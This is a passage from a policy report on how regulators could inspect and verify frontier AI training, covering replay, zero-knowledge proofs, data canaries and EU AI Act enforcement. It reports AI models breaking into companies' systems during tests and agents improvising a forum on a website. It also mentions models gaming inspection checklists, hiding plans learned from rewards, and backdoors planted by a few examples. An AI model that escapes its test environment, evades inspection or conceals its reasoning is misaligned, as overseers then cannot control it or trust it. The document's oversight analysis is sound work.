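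Legislators could raise the fine instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours better detection, and its version of the condition suggests why. A firm complies only if the cost of complying is less than the chance of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses, such as lost customers. Doubling the chance of detection therefore raises the firm's expected loss by more than doubling the fine would, because the fine is only part of what the firm loses if it is caught.

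Larger fines can also lead to fewer inspections without reducing cheating, an effect game theorists call the "paradox of penalties." *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives it for a game between an AI system and its auditor. Inspections cost money, so an inspector who expects a large fine to deter companies will visit less often. In equilibrium, the inspector visits just often enough to make the expected fine equal the gain from cheating. If the fine doubles, the visits halve, and companies cheat as often as before. This assumes that inspectors can choose how often they visit, but a statute can set a minimum. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, generally carried out a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, and its web page *Examinations*, archived in 2016, attributes the minimum frequency to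 statute.

The model leaves out several factors that could strengthen deterrence. A company caught breaking a safety rule may lose customers, staff and investors. An authority may be able to order an AI model off the market, and for a firm that earns half of its €20 billion a year from that model, each month of withdrawal would cost over €800 million, more than the maximum fine. Employees may also report a breach between inspections. An independent 20 per cent chance of such a report would raise the chance of detection under yearly visits without logs from 12 to 29 per cent. Other omitted factors weaken deterrence, because authorities seldom impose the maximum fine and companies can spend years contesting it in court.

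### Inspectors who stay on site

Some industries are inspected more often than once a year. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two, and there are about 150 in total, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On a typical day they may visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have any safety concerns. Much of this work is reading records and talking to people who might otherwise become whistleblowers, so resident inspectors raise q as well as the number of visits.

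Banking has a similar arrangement. According to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), examiners work full time at the largest and most complex banks, and every large or midsize bank has its own full-time examiner-in-charge.

Inspectors who stay for years may come to see the company as its managers do. The NRC therefore limits inspectors to seven years at one plant and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with its staff, and the OCC rotates its examiners-in-charge. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reports that international regulators went further when Tom Curry, then head of the OCC, asked them to review the agency. They recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks.

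The amount of inspection can change even when inspectors are always on site. When the NRC's current programme began in 2000, it required about 2,165 hours of baseline inspection per site each year, according to a 2026 vote by an NRC commissioner. That is roughly one person's full-time work. In March 2026 the agency adopted changes that keep two resident inspectors at each plant but, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut baseline hours by 38 per cent. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut with 25 years of evidence that plants had become safer and that some inspections found very little. A September letter to the agency's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questions whether the agency has adequately assessed how its many reforms together affect safety. Frontier AI has no comparable record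 for deciding which inspections are unnecessary.

Another way to set the interval is to base it on how quickly a breach could become dangerous, as the IAEA does for nuclear safeguards. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should be able to detect missing material in about the time a state would need to turn it into weapon parts, though they may take longer in states where they have found no sign of undeclared activity. For a training practice, the equivalent would be the time from when the practice starts to when anyone first uses the model, including the developer's own staff. If that were six weeks, a yearly visit would be far too slow, even with perfect logs, because the inspector would learn of the breach months after the model was in use. Logs help an authority punish and so deter breaches, but someone has to read them quickly to stop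 a breach from causing harm.

Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to what it covers. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and use automated monitoring for a product's day-to-day behaviour. They warn that even a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Where the comparisons fail

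Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a model for its plan, announced in September 2026, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can also escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has neither that protection nor those powers. Even a supervisor that has such powers may not use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

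Even a proper supervisor would face problems at an AI company that bank examiners do not. *Who Can Say No?* collects fifty older checks on power, from football referees to missile inspections, and concedes that frontier AI "breaks each analogy somewhere". Its authors name four weak points:

- **Speed.** A new model may replace the old one before a reviewer has finished with it.
- **Borders.** A bank supervisor's powers are largely national, while a developer can move work abroad.
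- **Irreversibility.** A carmaker can recall a faulty car, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
- **The system under inspection.** An AI model may be able to read the checklist and plan around it.

The last difference is the most serious for the model above because it reduces q. A reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is in the control room. The other three differences affect how soon an inspector has to act and whether acting still helps.

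Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. They compare this to quarantine, under which ships waited outside the harbour because checking was slower than sailing. Under such a rule, how often inspectors visited would matter less, since the developer would have to wait for them. But if a developer revised its post-training every six weeks and each review took eight, the cycle would grow from six weeks to fourteen. They offer their historical examples as "principles, not proof", and three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

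### Are there only a few runs to inspect?

Few companies train frontier models, which should make inspection easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and that the few able to carry out frontier training runs do so "only once or twice a year". That would be five to twenty runs a year worldwide. A regulator could plan for that many, and Belfield suggests that it might eventually approve each run before it starts, as regulators do for rocket launches.

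The claim holds up fairly well for pre-training. Epoch AI's central projection works out at around 16 models above 10^26 FLOP a year up to the start of 2027. But that count excludes later rounds of post-training on the same model. Brundage and colleagues note that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products. Belfield assumed that progress would keep coming largely from bigger training runs, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less compelling if it did not.

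If eight developers each revised their post-training every six weeks, a regulator would have about 70 rounds to inspect each year. An audit that took several months could not keep up with even one developer.

But the small number of companies also makes permanent inspection affordable. Two resident inspectors at each of the eight would total 16 people, about a tenth of the NRC's resident force, and even ten at each would total only 80. Resident inspectors would not have to guess when the next important run would begin, and they could read the logs in time to stop a release. It would be harder to find 80 people who understood the logs and did not already work for the companies.

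## Can an outsider verify how a model was trained?

An inspector needs a way to check that a developer's training records are true. The argument's fourth premise, that a breach leaves little trace in the finished model, is mostly right, so examining the model is of little use. But an outsider can also check the training itself, by re-running parts of it or by asking for a mathematical proof. Researchers have made fast progress on both methods, though mostly with small models and mostly on checking which data a developer used.

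### Testing a model and auditing its training

An audit of training tries to establish what the developer did to a model, but testing the model's behaviour may not reveal this, because very different training can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two developers train the same base model to write code. One scores only whether the code runs, while the other also scores the chain of thought, which would break the hypothetical ban. Both models end up writing good code with clear reasoning. If the second model's reasoning looks a little tidier, the cause could be the banned scoring or tidy examples in the fine-tuning data.

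Training data sometimes leave a trace. A model may repeat a passage word for word or predict it unusually well, and auditors use such signs to work out whether a particular item was in the training data, a method called membership inference. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) points out that this works poorly for reinforcement learning, which mostly changes a model's style and does not teach it specific text. Even for ordinary training, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that membership inference cannot reliably confirm or refute the use of a particular record, especially in large models.

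Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-1B* that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see the behaviour.

### What an inspector would need

An inspector who wants to know how a developer trained a model therefore needs evidence from the training itself.

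| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | How the software calculated each update, which grader it used and what text the grader received | Whether this version of the code is the one that ran |
| Data records, in order of use | Which examples the model learned from | Where the examples came from |
| Checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model) | The model's state at known moments | What happened between those moments, unless someone re-runs that stretch |
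| Logs of attempts and scores | What the grader rewarded in practice | Whether the logs are complete |
| Staff interviews | Why people made a choice, and whether any training took place outside the records | Anything staff have forgotten or won't discuss |

Most verification methods use hashes to stop a developer from rewriting its records later. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A developer that submits the hashes of its checkpoints and data to an authority during training cannot swap in different files afterwards. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, so the developer can keep its files secret until an inspector asks for a particular one. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) noted that checking only some stretches of training also means the developer has to disclose only the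 data used in those stretches.

### Re-running part of the training

The best-known method of this kind is proof-of-learning (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), originally meant to let developers prove that they owned a model. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training, along with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier then chooses some of the intervals. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the updates on the same data, and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint. The interval passes if the distance is within a set tolerance.

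Re-running an entire training run to verify it would cost as much as the original run, and few developers would agree to hand over all their data and weights. Proof-of-learning, which Shavit adapted to government rules on large training runs, has the verifier check only some stretches of the run. In the original version of proof-of-learning, the verifier checks the stretches in which the model changed most. *SciCheck* (2026) picks them at random, using a random number generated only after the developer has handed over its hashes, so the developer cannot know in advance which stretches will be checked.

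The chance of catching a false training record grows with the number of random checks. Suppose a developer spent six of 26 weeks of post-training on a forbidden practice and falsified the records for those weeks. Each check would have a 6/26 chance of landing on a false stretch, so 20 checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing the falsification. If the developer had falsified only one stretch in 10,000, the same 20 checks would have a 0.2 per cent chance. Replay is therefore likely to catch long deceptions but miss brief ones, including the few examples that might plant a backdoor. If the developer recorded the forbidden practice truthfully, the inspector can find it by reading the records, without replay.

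The main costs of verifying a frontier training run are chips and storage. Replaying 1 per cent of a run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million and require equipment similar to the original. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) calculate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. A hundred copies would need 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a company with a frontier data centre.

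The tolerance is harder to set. Computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions affects the answer. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, so a replay rarely matches the original exactly, even when the developer has reported the training honestly. The verifier has to accept small differences, and can't easily tell whether one comes from rounding or from a small deviation by the developer.

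For its OPEN-1B training run, the company Gensyn fixed the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way the chips combined their results, so that a replay gives exactly the same bits on a home computer as on data-centre chips. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 updates. It released the full pre-training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 updates and a tool that replays any single update. The original run used 48 H100 chips for about four weeks, so one chip would need years to replay it all. Gensyn plans to have many volunteers check a few updates each.

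An outsider who checks every update can establish that the declared data and code produced this exact model and that nothing else did. No other method described so far offers that certainty. But Donaghy and colleagues report that training OPEN-1B cost about five times as much as it would have with standard software. That limited them to a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on average. The run took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens), roughly 1/2,600 of the EU's compute threshold. It also covered only pre-training, so there were no rewards to audit.

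A government inspector would not need everything that Gensyn provided. The developer could show its data and code in confidence instead of publishing them. The inspector could also use the same type of chip as the developer, which greatly reduces the overhead of exact replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, although some ways of splitting very large models across chips still add much more.

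Exact replay also makes it easier to settle disputes. *Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, describes a method for cases where two parties run the same training program and get different results. A referee compares their checkpoints and finds the first pair that differ. The parties then re-run only the stretch before that pair, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat the process until they find the first update on which they disagree. With 100 checkpoints in each round, three rounds would narrow a million updates to one, and the parties would repeat only about 1 per cent of the training. However, somebody other than the developer must first carry out the whole run, so for a frontier model the method would make more sense for a single contested stretch.

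### Checking while the model trains

Proof-of-learning leaves the checking until after training and requires large checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that does most of the verification work during training. Software runs next to the training program and writes a signed entry for each update, containing hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after the update. The software makes each fingerprint by combining the parameters in fixed, randomly chosen proportions, which yields a much smaller set of numbers. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, so it is hard to change the model between updates. The software also replays a random 1 per cent of the updates during training, so a developer who misreports an update risks being caught.

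The result is a certificate that an outsider can check without repeating the training. A verifier who can see the training data can check whether a given item was included or left out. A verifier with access only to the finished model can check for undeclared data but cannot confirm that the developer left a given item out. In experiments on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected almost every case in which the trainer secretly added, removed or replaced enough data to affect the model's behaviour. For the largest of these models, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

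These figures are encouraging, but they come from short stretches of training on two GPUs, a tiny fraction of a frontier run. The developer also has to install the software on its own machines. In the practical version, the certificate is reliable only if the developer cannot imitate or alter a small scrambled program on those machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that it cannot. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, the first use they propose, but a regulator facing a large company would probably want the program to run on hardware the regulator controls.

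### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer can use one to prove that it trained a model correctly on a fixed dataset while keeping the model and the data secret, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. This would suit developers who object to inspection mainly because they fear losing trade secrets.

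The developer first commits to the data and the model with something like a hash. It then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations, one for each small step, and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The verifier asks for answers at random points the developer could not have predicted. A developer that cheated would almost certainly fail, because a false step anywhere leads to inconsistent answers. Anyone can check the finished proof in seconds or less.

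Producing the proof takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the available systems. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of it takes two to four minutes on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would therefore take about one and a half to three days, which a patient regulator could accept. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step but don't give the size of the model. Their proofs can also show that the developer kept to a quota for each data source.

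Full training is much harder to prove because every parameter changes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proofs would multiply the cost of frontier training by roughly 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

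Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the developer prove a finished model's score on a test. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the questions. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations takes a little over two minutes, however long the training lasted. The auditor can be sure that the developer did not tune the model to the questions or substitute another model. Although the paper's title includes the words "proof of training", the method verifies only the model's test performance and reveals nothing about the data or rewards that produced it.

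Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the huge estimates apply only to existing designs. In their design, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure before training begins. During training, the developer records hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines, so some of the evidence does not come from the developer. The auditor later picks random steps, and the developer proves only a sample of the calculations in each. If 1 per cent of the numbers were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would have only about a 10^-20 chance of missing the error. The estimated cost to the developer is 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget. A developer could also promise to keep its computation below a set limit, and each proof would confirm that it had.

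Nobody has built this system. Its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each parameter should change, in the arithmetic that chips use. No one has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the whole scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that cryptographic proofs of training and special chips that would record training securely both still require research and development.

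Physical security could protect trade secrets sooner than zero-knowledge proofs could. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and re-running random samples in sealed facilities with no outside connection. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option if they mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that many international agreements could be verified without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. But a rule on how a developer trains its models would require more detailed evidence than a rule on whether a large training run took place.

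### Was this data used?

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, who work at Google, developed behavioural canaries for outsiders who can use a product but have no access to its training records. Suppose a company promises not to use its customers' documents in reinforcement learning. To check, the auditor poses as a customer and uploads documents that contain a rare marker. Whenever the model answers a question about one of them in an odd style, such as with a certain string of emoji, the auditor gives the answer a good rating. If the company trains on these conversations with the documents included, the model should become slightly more likely to use that style when a document contains the marker. The auditor later tests for this with new documents.

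To test this method, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half of them in breach of the promise. For questions about documents, the method detected 67 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the compliant models. Each group had only 50 models, so the uncertainty is large, with an interval of 33 to 77 per cent for the detection rate. For summaries of meetings, the detection rate was 60 per cent.

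A regulator could not fine a company on this evidence alone. If 10 companies out of 100 broke the promise, the method would flag about seven of them, along with nine innocent ones. It could still help a regulator decide where to inspect first. The auditor needs little cooperation beyond an interface that shows the probability the model assigns to each word. But the canaries made up about 1 per cent of the reinforcement-learning data in these experiments. At that rate, a developer that trains on tens of thousands of conversations would need a few hundred canaries, and a frontier developer that trains on millions would need far more.

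Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and the owner of a private problem set may want to know whether a developer has used it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the model before and after this training. Both versions answer each problem several times, and the test measures how much the success rate and the style of the answers have changed. A large change suggests that the problem was in the training set.

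Given one problem that the developer trained the model on and one that it didn't, the method ranks the first higher about 80 per cent of the time. It does worse on problems that the model could already solve, because training on them changes little. The auditor needs the weights of the finished model and either the earlier checkpoint or something very close to it. This is realistic for openly released models. For a closed frontier model, the developer would have to provide both, and an auditor with that much access could probably ask for the list of training problems as well.

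### Was this reward used?

A developer can use the same data with very different rewards. The developers of the two coding models in the example might use the same problems, and membership auditing would then give the same result for both. Even if the problems differed, the method could not identify the reward, because the auditor has to know the scoring rule before starting.

Cryptographers have also begun to work on rewards. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a particular score came from a particular reward model, a model that a developer trains to grade answers. The company that runs the reward model commits to its weights and attaches a proof to each score. For reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each proof takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce and two to five seconds to check. Even at the fastest speed, proving a million scores in a day would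 take about 580 GPUs, though an auditor could ask for a random sample. The proof does not show that the developer then used the score in training, or that the reward model favours good behaviour.

To prove that a developer used a certain reward, an auditor would have to connect several records, a problem that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as unsolved. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material, so to confirm that the logged attempts are genuine, the auditor has to know which version of the model made each one and which random numbers it used. If the reward follows a simple rule, such as whether the code passes its tests, the developer can include the rule in its committed procedure, but a reward model needs its own verified training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with simple rules for mathematics and code.

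An inspector with legal access could settle some questions about rewards without any of this cryptography. Under the hypothetical ban, the inspector would need to establish whether the grader received the chain of thought. An engineer could check the code, then take a random sample of logged attempts, run the declared grader on the final answers alone, and compare the results with the logged scores. If the chain of thought had affected 5 per cent of the scores, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This takes much less computation than replaying the training, since the grader only has to score each sampled answer again. It would work best with graders that always give the same answer the same score.

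The logged scores might still differ from those the developer used in training. To check that, the inspector would have to replay some of the updates, but OPEN-1B and Training Witnesses both demonstrate replay only for models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer. Interviewing staff is a check that takes fewer resources, because the engineers who ran the training know which grader they used in a given week and whether they trained the model outside the logged runs.

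## What can the European Union enforce?

An inspector can compare a developer's reward logs with its code only if the law gives access to both. In the European Union, the AI Act gives the Commission powers of access, which it exercises through its AI Office. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they build them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The AI Office could only ask developers whether they were complying until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to require them to answer.

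Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises developers to document which of their models the AI Office can already supervise.

### From documents to fines

Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. Officials can therefore ask a developer what it rewarded in reinforcement learning. But the Act doesn't require a log of every training run, so the developer may have only a summary to give them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques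 de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, then fine it if it still doesn't reply.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Office can do this when the documents leave questions unanswered, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, warns of a systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the right to request technical access, including source code, as the most significant part of this power. The code might show, for example, whether a grader received the chain of thought. Article 92 doesn't specify whether "source code" includes the software that ran the training, so a developer could argue that it doesn't.

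Under Article 93, the AI Office can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious grounds for concern. No EU rule forbids developers from scoring a model's chain of thought. But if an evaluation found that a model was hiding dangerous plans, and the developer's documents suggested that the model had learned to do so from its rewards, the AI Office could order the developer to reduce the risk, which would probably mean retraining the model. The AI Office would first have to establish a serious danger, which is much harder than establishing that someone used a forbidden method.

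Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

Article 101 sets the same 3 per cent ceiling on fines for refused or misleading answers as for other breaches. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, also gives this figure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but that belongs to Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. The lower ceiling would be a weaker deterrent, because a firm with a turnover of €20 billion would risk only €200 million by withholding records that might lead to a fine of €600 million. Under Article 101, withholding them could also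 bring a fine of €600 million, so the firm has much less to gain by doing so.

### Commitments that become binding

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requires any measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

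In the chain-of-thought example, the developer might offer to hide the reasoning from its graders and to store its reward logs for a year. Once the Commission made that offer binding, the developer would have a legal duty covering a specific training practice, even though no legislature had written one. The duty would probably fit the methods in use, because the developer would have helped draft it. This avoids much of the delay described in the argument's second premise, that binding rules take years to write.

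But such a duty binds only one company, and the Commission can't use this procedure unless that company offers a commitment. A commitment that names a technique can also become outdated, like a statute, though the Commission and the company could agree on a new one more quickly.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. These developers adopt a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each new model. In the report, the developer explains how it trained the model, which risks it assessed, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

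Signatories must update a model's report when they have reason to think that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computation when the model answers. A developer planning such a change to a model on the market must finish the new assessment and report before customers receive the changed version. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain stage of development or amount of training computation.

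This arrangement suits fast-changing methods better than a fixed schedule of inspections because a material change triggers a new report. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. If the developer decided that a new reward signal had not changed the model's risks, the AI Office would not learn of it until the next regular update. Signatories also keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years, far longer than any retention period in the inspection model above. However, these documents are summaries, and an inspector would need the logs to re-score a sample of logged attempts.

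Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests for information and to have to answer in greater detail. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company outside the Code and thinks visible differences in treatment would give such companies a reason to join.

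### Models in training and models kept in-house

The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Yet developers of models with systemic risk have to manage the risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run under the Commission's guidelines. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and whether the Act covers a model before it is on the market probably depends on what the developer does with it.

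The duties are clearest when a developer continues to train a model that is already on sale. They also apply to some extent during the first training run of a model meant for the EU market, since the developer must notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though a developer might reply that the exemption for development still protects it at that stage.

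The Act is weakest on models that a company never sells. Its recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties. One of them treats a model that a company builds into its own product as being on the market, but not if the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that grades a commercial model's answers during training could well be essential to that product, whereas a model that staff use to try out research ideas probably is not. Andrš's argument that the Act can cover models kept in-house is therefore plausible for some uses and doubtful for others.

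This uncertainty became a practical problem in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, the models that entered Hugging Face's systems were GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and a more capable model that the company had not released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that developers may not have to report future ones. The rules would be harder to apply to an incident involving only an unreleased model, even a more dangerous one.

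### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in the week of 24 August 2026, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that this had happened "this week". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests the same day. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the exact date as Monday 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so it was in a good position to know. Some press coverage also mentions 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing. *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) carried a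 written statement by Virkkunen that day.

The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The spokesman said the requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Virkkunen said the companies received questions about copyright, and some developers of "the most advanced" models received questions about security. The two accounts are compatible if most companies received a basic set of questions and a smaller group received more. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which supports this reading.

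Virkkunen said the Commission's security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside security recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. None of the questions she described concerned rewards or graders. When the spokesman spoke of how companies train their models, he may have meant mainly the data.

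Virkkunen did not name the companies in August, and said that the Commission had left out some developers it was already in close contact with. In October she disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office sent them after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Her description of the topics closely matches the August questions, so these may have been the August requests.

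By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This is the known question closest to a training practice, because a developer's choice of rewards can affect whether a model's reasoning remains a reliable guide to what it is doing. In September, a spokesman had told Euractiv that the Commission was also discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers. Officials were therefore asking about some changes before companies had made them, though these conversations seem to have been informal.

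The Commission has also warned providers that it could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by late November the only known results were further questions, and the Commission had announced no fine, withdrawal or binding commitment. An open letter from three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computation and test results, since the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

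About three months passed between the first requests and the follow-up questions. A developer that revised its post-training every six weeks would have completed two revisions in that time. The AI Office could still ask about both and punish a breach if the developer had kept the records, but it could no longer stop either.

### How officials learn of an incident

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, said after the Hugging Face incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the news became public. Both statements could be true, because developers report incidents to the Commission's AI Office and not to Parliament, but the AI Office still depended on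 the companies to tell it.

OpenAI did not formally report every incident. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report on this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

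The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The AI Office could challenge such a reading, but only if it learns of the incident, and in the RubyGems case outsiders revealed the facts.

The AI Office has opened other channels that do not depend on the developer's management. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure whistleblower tool through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate complaints channel. They may notice that a model behaves badly or is poorly documented, but they seldom see how it was trained. The whistleblower tool is more promising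 for uncovering training practices because the engineers who ran the training can use it.

### How many people are checking?

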